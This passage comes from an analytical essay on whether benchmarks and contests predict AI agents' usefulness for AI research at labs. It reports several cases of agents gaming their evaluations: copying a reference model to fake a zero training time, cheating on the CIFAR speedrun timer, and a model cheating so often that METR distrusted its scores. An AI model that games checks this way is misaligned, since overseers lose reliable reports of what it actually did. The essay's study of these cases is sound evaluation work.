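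Scope matters least for kernel tuning, because kernels have well-defined inputs and outputs. An engineer at a lab can often work on one in isolation, although she eventually has to fit it into the surrounding code. Scope matters far more for infrastructure. METR needed tasks that it could afford to run many times, so every RE-Bench environment works with six GPUs or fewer. Faults that appear only when thousands of chips exchange data can't occur in these environments, so a good score is very weak evidence that an agent could keep a large training run going.

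Large jobs don't always favour people. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says this is because people find it hard to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. But the job could be divided into many repairs. The bias from small scope is probably strongest in systems whose parts depend on one another, where a change in one place causes trouble somewhere else.

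Clear goals are also fairly realistic for kernels and training speed, since both the tests and the lab's own goal require the same output in less time. But timing the code doesn't show whether colleagues can understand it or whether it will break when someone changes the model next month, and a lab needs both to go well. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* gives an idea of how large the gap between passing tests and writing acceptable code can be. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in open-source projects, the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

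Fixing bugs differs from making code faster, and agents' code has improved quickly. Many at Anthropic thought Claude's code was still worse than their own in late 2025 and about equal by the following May. But an engineer who reads only the test result still can't tell whether a colleague would accept the change. A starter-code score will therefore tend to overstate how much of an agent's output is usable in lab work on mature shared code.

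Starter-code tasks remove more of the job in data and evaluation work, where the researcher often has to create the score that the task supplies. A high score on such a task shows only that an agent could do the part of the job that comes after the difficult choice of what to measure.

METR makes a similar distinction when it judges new models. In September 2026, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, whose results are easy to check. It relied mainly on a low-budget version of the nanoGPT speedrun (a contest to train a small language model quickly) and on information from Anthropic. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

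Fast feedback helps agents because it lets them try many things. If a test run takes five minutes, an agent can do up to 96 in an eight-hour attempt. If testing a new data mixture takes two days, a researcher gets five results in ten days, and so does an agent with the same chips, so an agent that relies on quick trial and error loses most of its advantage. Slow feedback hardly affects kernel tuning, since timing a kernel takes seconds. It most affects changes to a pre-training recipe, because the result that matters may come only after a long and expensive run. Testing on small models shortens the wait, but researchers must still judge which results will hold at full size. Among the seven environments, only the scaling-law experiment requires much of that judgement.

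### Easy gains, unfamiliar code and imperfect checks

Kernel tuning is the lab job closest to the tests in scope, goals and feedback, but it is also where RE-Bench's easy improvements mislead most. An agent that earns its first points on RE-Bench by finding obvious waste might find none in a kernel that a lab's specialists have already tuned. The tests are a better guide for new kernels, which nobody has tuned yet.

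The experts in RE-Bench were also new to the code in each task. Lab engineers mostly work on code they already know, and someone who wrote a training script last year doesn't need two hours to understand it. Agents had a fourfold lead at two hours partly because the experts were still reading. In a lab, that lead would have been smaller for almost every job, and smallest for infrastructure, where much of what an engineer knows about past failures may not be written down. By 2026, the experts' unfamiliarity with the code matters less for the best models, which no longer need a head start to do well, but it still affects any comparison that gives people only a few hours.

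An agent can also satisfy automatic checks without doing the work. Parikh described a run in which an agent had to make a training job faster. It skipped the training, altered the reference model and copied it into place, so the result met all the criteria with a training time of zero. METR noticed, but a subtler shortcut, such as a kernel that returns slightly wrong numbers for rare inputs, would be harder to catch and could do real damage in a long training run. An unnoticed shortcut makes the score too high. Labs face the same risk when they let agents optimize their own code, and speedup multiples don't include the hours that staff spend checking for such shortcuts.

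### Where the tests may understate agents

Some features of RE-Bench work against agents. METR made only a limited effort to improve their performance, and better prompts and tools would probably have raised their scores. METR also avoided problems with solutions widely available online, which is one reason it banned division in one task and chose Rust over C++, which contest programmers commonly use, in another. This was sensible for a test of problem-solving, but much incremental lab work applies published methods, and there an agent's broad memory is a legitimate advantage.

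METR compared people and agents by time because it was simpler to keep equal than money, but this also leaves out a difference in price. According to The Cognitive Revolution, an expert costs at least $100 an hour, and Parikh guessed, with little confidence, that an agent's tokens cost between a few dollars and tens of dollars an hour.

Suppose the expert costs $150 an hour, the agent costs $10 an hour, and each uses six graphics processors at $2 an hour apiece. Eight hours of the expert's work then cost about $1,300, and 64 hours of the agent's cost about $1,400. For about the price of one human attempt, a lab could run the agent eight times for eight hours each and keep the best result. If it ran all eight attempts at once, it would have the result the same day.

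This advantage shrinks as experiments grow. With 1,000 processors instead of six, the expert's eight hours would cost about $17,000 and the agent's 64 hours almost $129,000, nearly all of it for chips. Repeated attempts are therefore useful in kernel tuning and small experiments, but of little use in a large training run that a lab can afford only once. They also require a trustworthy score to identify the best of the eight results.

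Parikh reported that sixteen half-hour runs did much better than a single eight-hour run, although both used the same amount of computing time. Restarting got the agents of 2024 out of the loops they fell into, so judging them by one long run would have underestimated what a lab could get out of them.

### People and agents on the same task

Most of these comparisons pit an agent working alone against a human expert, but at a lab the two usually work together. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, tried to measure how much a better model helps in that situation. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, the same kind of task as in one of the RE-Bench environments.

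Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that participants using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. METR describes this as a 1.8x speedup (8/4.4).

Everyone did the same work, so the result isn't affected by people choosing different tasks once they have better AI, as surveys of lab staff can be. Random assignment also kept the more skilled participants from choosing Fable 5 for themselves, though chance can still leave the groups in a pilot uneven.

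The 1.8x is a ratio of human working hours, so it is closer to what a lab wants to know than Anthropic's 52x, which is a ratio of running times. But it compares one AI model with another, not with working without AI. The final products may also differ only modestly. If the Opus 4.6 group spent its last three and a half hours making the script only 5% faster, then reaching that level early saved Fable 5 users a lot of working time but made little difference to the script's running time. And because the clock counted only active human work, an agent could in principle run unattended for an hour without using up any of the eight hours.

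The task also had a clear goal and a result that anyone could time, so the figure applies best to performance engineering. A researcher who spends most of her week deciding what to test, or waiting for a large run to finish, would probably gain less from the same change of model. But the pilot did show a difference in performance engineering that a pass rate would have hidden. Opus 4.6 already passes 97% of its RE-Bench runs, so a later model can improve on that by at most three percentage points, yet on this script its successor saved people nearly half their working time.

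## Improving code that experts have already tuned

The main technical doubt about starter-code results is that a lab's own code may have much less room for improvement than the code in a test, because of the effort already spent on it.

Suppose a simple training program takes 100 seconds, and an expert who applies every technique she knows gets it down to 4. An agent that starts from the simple version and knows most of the same techniques might reach 5 seconds, a twentyfold speedup. The same agent, with the same abilities, would gain much less by starting from the expert's version, because most of what it knows is already in the code. It might find one thing she missed and reach 3.9 seconds, which cuts the time by 2.5%.

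Nobody can directly measure how much a program could still be improved, since that would require knowing the best possible version. But researchers can estimate how much effort the next improvement will take, and they can have agents start from code that many skilled people have already worked on.

### A public contest with well-tuned code

Labs keep their training code private, so researchers use a public contest as a stand-in for it. In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters on web text until its loss on text held back from training falls to 3.28. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the shortest training time wins. Contestants may change the network design, the optimizer, the settings and the low-level code. They publish what they did, and each new record builds on the last.

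Training took about 45 minutes when the contest began in May 2024. By January 2025 contestants had cut it to 3 minutes, and it stayed near 3 minutes until July. The program already contained a long list of techniques by then, but the record kept falling. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a drop to 2 minutes and 20 seconds by October 2025, and in March 2026 the record was 85.56 seconds, less than half the July time. Agents had a small part in this; in April 2026 METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to them.

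The contest is far smaller than any frontier training run, but some of its results carry over. The optimizer Muon, which contestants first developed for the speedrun, is now widely used elsewhere.

### The price of a 1% improvement

In July 2026 METR used the speedrun to compare the cost of progress made by people and by agents. To estimate the cost for people, it interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records. Together these improved training time by 9.8% and took about 142 hours, or 14 hours per 1%, with most of the time spent on ideas that failed. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's total for the six interview records was about 37% too low, so METR scaled all its estimates up, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour that comes to $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

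The records may well have taken more work than estimated. One of the two contestants spent roughly another 500 hours over the year thinking about the contest and discussing ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours the six records took on average. The estimate also leaves out the work of outside researchers whose papers contestants drew on.

The cost of an improvement roughly indicates how much room for improvement is left. Before the 19th record, in January 2025, a 1% improvement cost only about $200, because contestants were mostly using techniques that other people had already worked out. After that record, it cost about twelve times as much.

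Surprisingly, the price then stayed roughly level. METR puts this in terms of a standard economic model of research:

growth rate of efficiency = R × A^(−β)

Here A is the efficiency reached so far, R is research effort, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. A doubled between the 3-minute and 1.5-minute records. If β were 1, a further 1% improvement would have taken twice as much effort at the second record as at the first. METR found that it took about the same effort throughout, so 2^β is about 1 and β is about 0. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the hours used in the calculation are rough estimates. Still, the result doesn't suggest that the program has little room left for improvement, even after dozens of records.

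### Where the human and agent curves cross

METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. To find it, METR plots improvement against dollars spent for both. Over a short range, the human curve is nearly straight, rising 1% for every $2,500. The agent's curve typically rises faster at first and then flattens, so the human curve eventually crosses it.

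In the example below, the agent's results are invented and the human results follow METR's rate.

| Money spent | Agent's improvement | Human improvement |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| $10,000 | 1.3% | 4.0% |

The curves cross at $3,000, which is the expenditure horizon. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

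A sensible lab would stop using this agent well before the horizon. The first $1,000 spent on it yields a 1% improvement that would have cost $2,500 in human labour, saving $1,500. The next $2,000 yields only another 0.2%, which a person could supply for $500. The horizon therefore measures ability, and it can be considerably larger than the money an agent saves.

In the actual test, METR started six models from the 78th record. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and chips over five days, and had 32 H100s for its experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%, which gave it a horizon of $2,300. By comparison, METR values all the human work on the contest up to April 2026 at about $250,000.

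The agents' own scores looked better than this because timings of the same program vary from run to run. If the timings of an 85-second program have a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, an agent that times 100 equally fast versions once each and keeps the best result will typically appear to save about one second, or more than 1%. When METR reran each apparent new best at least 40 times, the gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared.

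Some of the genuine gains were not worth keeping either. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes made by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and judged that about 70% of the ideas could go into the shared program. He liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips, which was based on a study of how long each training step took. He rejected changes that worked only because they fitted the exact target, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of 3.28. He described much of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs", which he would accept but considered less useful for other models. That would matter to a lab, which wants improvements that still work on its next model.

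The acceptable ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Those ideas alone gave Opus 4.8 a speedup of only about 0.9%, so its horizon is at most the $2,250 that people would charge for the same gain.

The horizons also depend heavily on the human price of a 1% improvement, which is the least certain number in the calculation. Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120 if that price is $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it is $10,000. Its maximum speedup doesn't depend on the human price, so I would give it more weight than any of the horizons.

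METR's set-up was also wasteful. Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, while the human contestants usually worked on a single chip. One of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". METR expects that a better set-up would make the agents cheaper but probably not get them much further, because their curves had already flattened. An agent whose curve stayed above the human line at every budget would have no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this happened across all frontier AI research, it would count as automated research under many labs' definitions.

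### Why agents lead early and fall behind later

If an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, it isn't obvious why a lab couldn't run it ten times and get ten times the gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this with a tree full of apples, each standing for a possible improvement. A robot picks cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. A person is slower and can reach the whole tree. With the total number of apples set to 1, the share still on the tree is

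remaining = λ × e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ) × e^(−hH)

where λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, H and A are the amounts spent on the person and the robot, and h and a are the rates at which they find apples. Both work on the low apples, so both H and A appear in the first term. Only the person's spending appears in the second.

Suppose the tree has 100 apples, 30 of them low, and that h is 0.1 and a is 1 for every $1,000 spent. For $1,000, the robot picks 19 apples and the person picks between 9 and 10. For $10,000, the robot picks nearly all 30 low apples and the person picks 63. The curves cross at about $3,400, where each has picked 29. A second $3,400 robot run would then find one more apple.

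The same equation gives the point at which to switch from the robot to the person, namely when an extra dollar brings the same return from either:

A = (1/a) × ln[λ(a − h) / ((1 − λ)h)]

With these numbers, A is ln(0.27/0.07), or about 1.35. The owner should spend the first $1,350 on the robot and everything after that on the person.

In the apple-picking model, earlier human work reduces the agent's headroom but doesn't make the agent worse value than a person. If people have already spent $10,000 on the tree, about 37 apples remain, and only 11 of them are low, so the robot can add at most 11 apples instead of 30. But the person's next $1,000 also buys less, by the same proportion, so the crossing point is still at $3,400. Earlier work by a similar agent does make the agent worse value, because once one robot has spent $3,400, only one low apple is left and the person is the better choice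 from the first dollar.

In labs that already use agents on their own code, a second agent of the same generation may find very little left to improve, while a more capable one can find improvements that the first missed and make rapid progress for a time. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect each generation of agents to bring a jump in progress followed by diminishing returns, although frequent releases may smooth out these jumps. METR's starting point already included some improvements by agents, which probably reduced the gains METR measured.

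The model's result about human work rests on the questionable assumption that people find easy and hard improvements at the same rate. If experts take the easy improvements first, their tuning removes exactly the ones that agents could have found, and the original doubt about headroom applies again. Researchers can also only infer the limit of an agent's ability from where it stops, so the model can't predict which improvements a new agent will find. Nor does the model account for human discoveries that create new opportunities for agents, for instance when a new optimizer comes with settings that nobody has tuned yet.

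In one passage, Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that agents in March 2026 could contribute about a week of professional work to a well-tuned program. In another, they estimate about a month. METR's later result is lower, since the $3,300 horizon of Opus 4.8 equals 22 hours of professional work at $150 an hour.

### Prime Intellect's 153 runs

Agents did far better on another track of the same contest. In August 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models and builds tools for autonomous research, published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers 153 runs with 18 models. The runs used the optimizer track, where the network and the training text are fixed and contestants may change only the optimizer, the parameters' starting values and related settings. The score is the number of training steps (rounds of corrections to the parameters) needed to reach a loss of 3.28,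 regardless of how long each step takes.

The agents started from a tuned baseline that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, which closed 81.7% of the gap. The table shows the best run for six of the models.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
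| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

The agents had no internet access. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times with fixed random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices in a run) and bring the average loss below 3.27859. This threshold was slightly below the contest's target, which cut the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand. The baseline passes the contest's own check at 3,250 steps but needed 40 more to pass this stricter one. If the human record also needed 40 more, Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap between the baseline and that record.

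Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 is partly due to how long it kept improving. After 24 hours the two were 35 steps apart, which is less than the 54 or so steps that Prime Intellect found typically separate two runs of the same model at that point. But half of Fable 5's gain came after the first day, so its progress slowed much later than that of the agents in METR's test.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and almost all the models found similar ideas. The differences came from how they ran their experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after a single bad result, or took a crash in their own code as evidence against it. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments with several seeds and retested failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Opus 5 set a new best by retuning a setting under a new recipe.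 Late in its run, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that each made the result worse alone but improved it together.

They also dealt better with noise. Prime Intellect had given the agents an estimate of the noise that was slightly too high, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself. In 42 runs it also found that two runs with the same seed differ a little, though by much less than runs with different seeds. An agent that knows this can compare two recipes on the same seed and detect a smaller difference without using more compute. These runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking.

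This kind of skill would be useful in a lab, where a researcher also has to decide whether a small gain is real. It covers part of what people mean by research taste, but only for problems that already have a score.

### Why the two studies give different impressions

METR's best agent gained 1.5%, while Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the baseline and the human record. Part of the contrast comes from how the results are expressed. Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17% from the baseline, and the human record is 21% below the baseline.

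The two studies also tested different models. The newest in METR's were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while Prime Intellect's included Fable 5, which made about twice the gain of Opus 4.8. But this can't fully explain the difference in results, because both studies tested Opus 4.8. It gained about 1.5% in METR's and cut the number of steps by 8% in Prime Intellect's. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is based on seconds and the other on steps, but a fivefold difference for the same model suggests that the task mattered a great deal.

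The starting code probably explains much of the difference. METR's agents began at the March 2026 record and showed no knowledge of later ones, so they could improve on it only by going beyond what the contestants had already found. Prime Intellect's agents began at a baseline that people had already beaten by 21%. These agents couldn't look up how, but they could draw on what they had learned in training, and the components of their best recipes resembled published methods. They were catching up with human work, and none of them surpassed it.

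When METR first ran agents from an older speedrun record of about five minutes, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and used techniques from later records. METR left those runs out of its results. A model can't recall a lab's unpublished improvements in this way unless the lab has trained it on them, so a test that starts from old public code may overstate how well an agent would improve the lab's own code.

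The optimizer track also had more room for improvement. It was newer and very active. The human record was 2,990 steps in May 2026 and had fallen another 13% by August. On the main track, by contrast, METR's agents started from the 78th successive record. Counting steps also makes some improvements easier, because an optimizer that needs fewer steps counts as an improvement even if each step takes longer.

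Prime Intellect's agents had more time too, up to 8.7 days against METR's five. They didn't clearly have more computing power, since each used eight chips and METR's had 32. But Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued the most promising one, which raises the result even if the model is no better. METR reported a single run for each model.

An earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), lies between the two. Its agents worked on the optimizer track with internet access and could build on the latest human records. After about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours of chip time, Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human 2,990. METR's agents made a similar improvement near the frontier of the main track. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. When the rules required every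 idea to be new, the agents couldn't improve on the baseline.

### A record that an agent did beat

In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 beat the record in the CIFAR speedrun, where contestants train a network to recognize small images with 94% accuracy on a single A100 chip. Fable 5 cut the record by 7.6%, from 1.98 seconds to 1.83. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started from the same code and found no improvement. All three models had five attempts with 100 million tokens each.

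Most of Fable 5's gain came from training on shrunken images first and moving to full size later. The network needs slightly more training this way, but the faster early steps save more time than that adds. People had used this trick for years in contests with larger images, but nobody had added it to the public CIFAR programs. Fable 5 tried it in four of its five attempts. Both older models also had the idea, but neither tested it.

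Fable 5 achieved a 22% improvement by the test's timer, but an audit upheld only about a third of that gain. Much of the measured gain came from cheating. The agent prepared training data before the clock started, submitted its program repeatedly to try to get a faster machine, and let the chip cool for a minute before each timed run.

The 7.6% still shows that experts can tune a program thoroughly yet miss a known idea from a neighbouring field. Agents with broad knowledge are well placed to find such ideas. But contestants had put less effort into the CIFAR record than into the main nanoGPT track, so there may have been more left to find.

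### AlphaEvolve and a lab's own code

Contests are only a proxy for production code. The clearest public example of an agent improving a frontier lab's own training code is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in a May 2025 paper of the same name. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the system bases new proposals on the most promising versions.

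Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to a kernel that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel splits each multiplication into smaller blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the chip. Experts had written rules for choosing the size, but AlphaEvolve found better ones, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

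The two percentages differ so much because the kernel is only a small part of training. A 23% increase in speed reduces the kernel's running time by about 19% (1 − 1/1.23). If that saved 1% of total training time, the kernel had taken about 5% of the total (0.01/0.19), which is the most that any speedup of the kernel could have saved.

A 1% saving is still worth a lot at this scale. If a training run uses 100,000 chips for 100 days at $2 per chip-hour, it costs $480 million, and a 1% saving is worth $4.8 million. In the nanoGPT speedrun, 1% saves less than a second on eight chips, which is worth a small fraction of a cent. A lab could pay $250,000 for a 1% improvement, a hundred times METR's human price, and recover the cost almost twenty times over in a single run. It could also use the saved computing power for more experiments, but the run would finish only one day sooner.

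AlphaEvolve also improved the way Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. The new rule recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average, and it had been in use for more than a year when Google DeepMind announced it. Google could test the rule in a simulator before deploying it.

These results count against the strong form of the doubt, that agents can do nothing useful with code specialists have tuned. But Google chose which results to publish and doesn't report how many kernels AlphaEvolve failed to improve, so the 23% can't be used to estimate what an agent would gain on a typical kernel. Each of these problems also came with a score that a computer could calculate, as in a starter-code task.

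A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core component of Google's infrastructure, regularly used in designing its next AI chips. In two days, the system had found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. It also achieved a 20% reduction in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. The update contains no new figure for Gemini's training time.

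It does report that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. This isn't a controlled comparison, because Klarna's figure covers the training of a whole model, while Google's 1% came from one kernel. But one would expect a gap of that size if Klarna's code had far more room for improvement than the code that trains Gemini.

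## Real lab assignments, from well specified to open-ended

AlphaEvolve always had a score to improve. Lab staff also give agents assignments that have no score, and sometimes no clear goal. Agents generally do worse when people specify less in advance, although one project at Anthropic seems to contradict this.

### An existing recipe for a smaller model

When OpenAI released its three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, staff said that Sol, the most capable, had post-trained Luna, the fastest and cheapest, by itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" to find the right training configurations, choose suitable graphics processors, launch the training script and check that everything was running correctly. OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said that a team of senior researchers might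 previously have done this job.

Her colleague Jason Liu later narrowed the claim. Most of the configuration already existed, because OpenAI had used it to post-train Sol. Sol had to adapt it to a smaller model and run the job. Liu still thought this was a huge deal, since two staff researchers would otherwise have needed perhaps two more weeks each.

Luna's post-training was a real and clearly incremental assignment at a frontier lab, so it supports the labs' claim more directly than a benchmark does. The prompt left the method open, but the existing recipe already defined most of what a good training run would look like. The saving is one employee's estimate for one job, and a single success doesn't show how often such jobs fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page safety report on the models doesn't mention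 the episode.

### OpenAI's self-improvement tests

OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), describes five tests of whether the models can help build better ones. OpenAI had just revised the set because models were close to the maximum score on one older test and another contained problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions.

| Test | What the agent has to do | OpenAI's assessment |
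|---|---|---|
| Internal research debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days | Sol is meaningfully better than GPT-5.5 but solves only some of the difficult bugs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a correct, fast kernel for OpenAI's own hardware | Sol performs strongly |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on one H100 chip | Sol is substantially better than GPT-5.5, but the set-up is small |
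| PostTrainBench Lite | Post-train a small open model for a given benchmark within five hours | Sol beats GPT-5.5 but often falls back on a few strategies |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning problems in the style of public competitions | The test is closer to its ceiling than the original but distinguishes models better |

The NanoGPT test is a starter-code task with this score:

score = (baseline time − agent's time) / baseline time

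The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it takes about 28% of the baseline's time and is 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. The scale compresses large speedups, so a program twice as fast as the best human solution would score only 86%.

PostTrainBench Lite leaves more to the agent, which has to choose the training data, method and settings. OpenAI normalizes the score much as METR does in RE-Bench. An unchanged base model gets 0, and one that matches an instruction-tuned version gets 1, the maximum. Another AI model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives a zero to any attempt it catches.

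The Decoder reported that Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on an index covering the whole set. The index is useful for comparing models, but its points don't correspond to shares of a researcher's job.

OpenAI concluded that none of the three models reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its framework for managing dangerous capabilities. The limits it found help explain why. Research debugging was not fully solved. Success on a small training program didn't demonstrate that Sol could design and operate a pre-training run at frontier scale. Sol also couldn't reliably design and carry out a complete post-training recipe for different models and goals. When it reasoned for longer, it sometimes optimized too narrowly for the evaluation, which made the result worse. METR separately judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. Sol had cheated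 so often on METR's software tasks that METR didn't trust the score, so it based its judgement on other tests and on incident reports from OpenAI.

So the same model could adapt an existing recipe for Luna but could not reliably devise one for a small open model. The comparison is imperfect because the benchmark allowed only five hours and a single chip. Still, both jobs were post-training, and they differed greatly in how much of the recipe people had supplied.

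### Sessions without a clear specification

Some of the work that Anthropic gives Claude is less specified than any of these tests. In one case, Claude investigated why Anthropic's training jobs crashed after a routine upgrade. It went through the running jobs and changed one environment setting at a time until it found the cause, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

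Claude could check its work quickly and reliably, because a job either crashed or kept running. OpenAI's debugging test gives a better idea of how often agents succeed at such work, because it includes the failures. Six of its tasks are also less specified than the crash was, since the model has to rediscover misbehaviour or a faulty training environment without being told what to look for.

Anthropic also sorts its coding sessions by difficulty and measures how often they succeed. In the hardest sessions, nobody has specified the problem clearly, and the engineer can't say in advance what a solution would be. Claude succeeded in 76% of these sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A second Claude model judges the sessions and counts one as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

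That rule is strict about corrections, but it relies on the judge to recognize a correct answer to a problem that the engineer found unclear, so a plausible wrong diagnosis could pass. The mix of sessions can also change as engineers learn what Claude is good at. If they stop giving it hopeless problems, the success rate rises even if the model stays the same, and if they give it harder ones, the rate understates the improvement. A rise of 50 points in six months is probably too large for such shifts to explain all of it. Outsiders have little chance to check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

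OpenAI groups its researchers' tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. From January to July 2026, agents' success rates generally rose across several of these groups. People still had to help a good deal, especially with complex tasks. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

The two companies' success rates aren't comparable. Suppose agents finish 80 of 100 long tasks correctly, but people have to correct the agent in 45 of those. The success rate is 80% if corrected tasks count as successes and 35% if they don't, as under Anthropic's rule. OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome its classifier can't establish. These are probably more open-ended than average, so the published rates may be a poor guide to success on work whose quality is hard to judge.

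Interventions also vary widely in the kind of help they provide. A researcher might supply a missing password, or she might notice that the agent has spent three hours testing the wrong hypothesis. Both count as one intervention, but an agent that needs the second kind of help can't work on a project unsupervised.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tried to measure this kind of judgement using past sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a model did badly on a benchmark. It selected 129 moments when the researcher took a direction that temporarily led the session off course. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then chose between the model's proposal and the researcher's actual step.

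The judge preferred the proposal of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in 51% of the 129 moments (about 66). For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it did so in 64% (about 83). With so few cases, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly eight points in either direction, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic itself points out that the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them bad, and a model would make 200 bad decisions, spread randomly across the same 1,000. If the two are compared only on the researcher's 50 bad decisions, the model would choose well about 40 times. It would do better in 80% of the comparisons despite making four times as many mistakes overall.

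The judging is also uneven, because the judge has evidence that the researcher's step led nowhere useful, while nobody tested the model's proposal, which might also have failed. And since the judge and the model being tested are both Claude models, the judge may favour suggestions that resemble its own. These problems affect every model in the test, so the rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone.

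Anthropic considers the test relevant because daily research is largely a chain of such decisions. But a project can go wrong even if each step sensibly follows from the last, for instance when the whole approach should be abandoned. One Anthropic employee said people's advantage still lies in "seeing the bigger picture".

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole projects, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers or remember them from training. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

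One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing the model's parameters. The other concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, for example in medicine or finance. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old. Without knowing the correct answers for the new data, the agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly.

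The team gave each project to Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw, a program that lets models from different companies work as agents. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on model use, additional credit for graphics processors and full internet access. The team extended the time limit from five days to six after the agents reported that their papers weren't good enough.

The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a reject, and the alarm paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject. They objected to arbitrary experiments, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and prose that was very hard to read. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, wrote that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could.

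The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and resembled the authors' own early ideas. One result, about when training on bad behaviour spreads to other situations, interested the researchers behind the personality paper.

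Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the logs:

1. The agents misjudged what publishable research requires. They rejected promising hypotheses after tests on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings.
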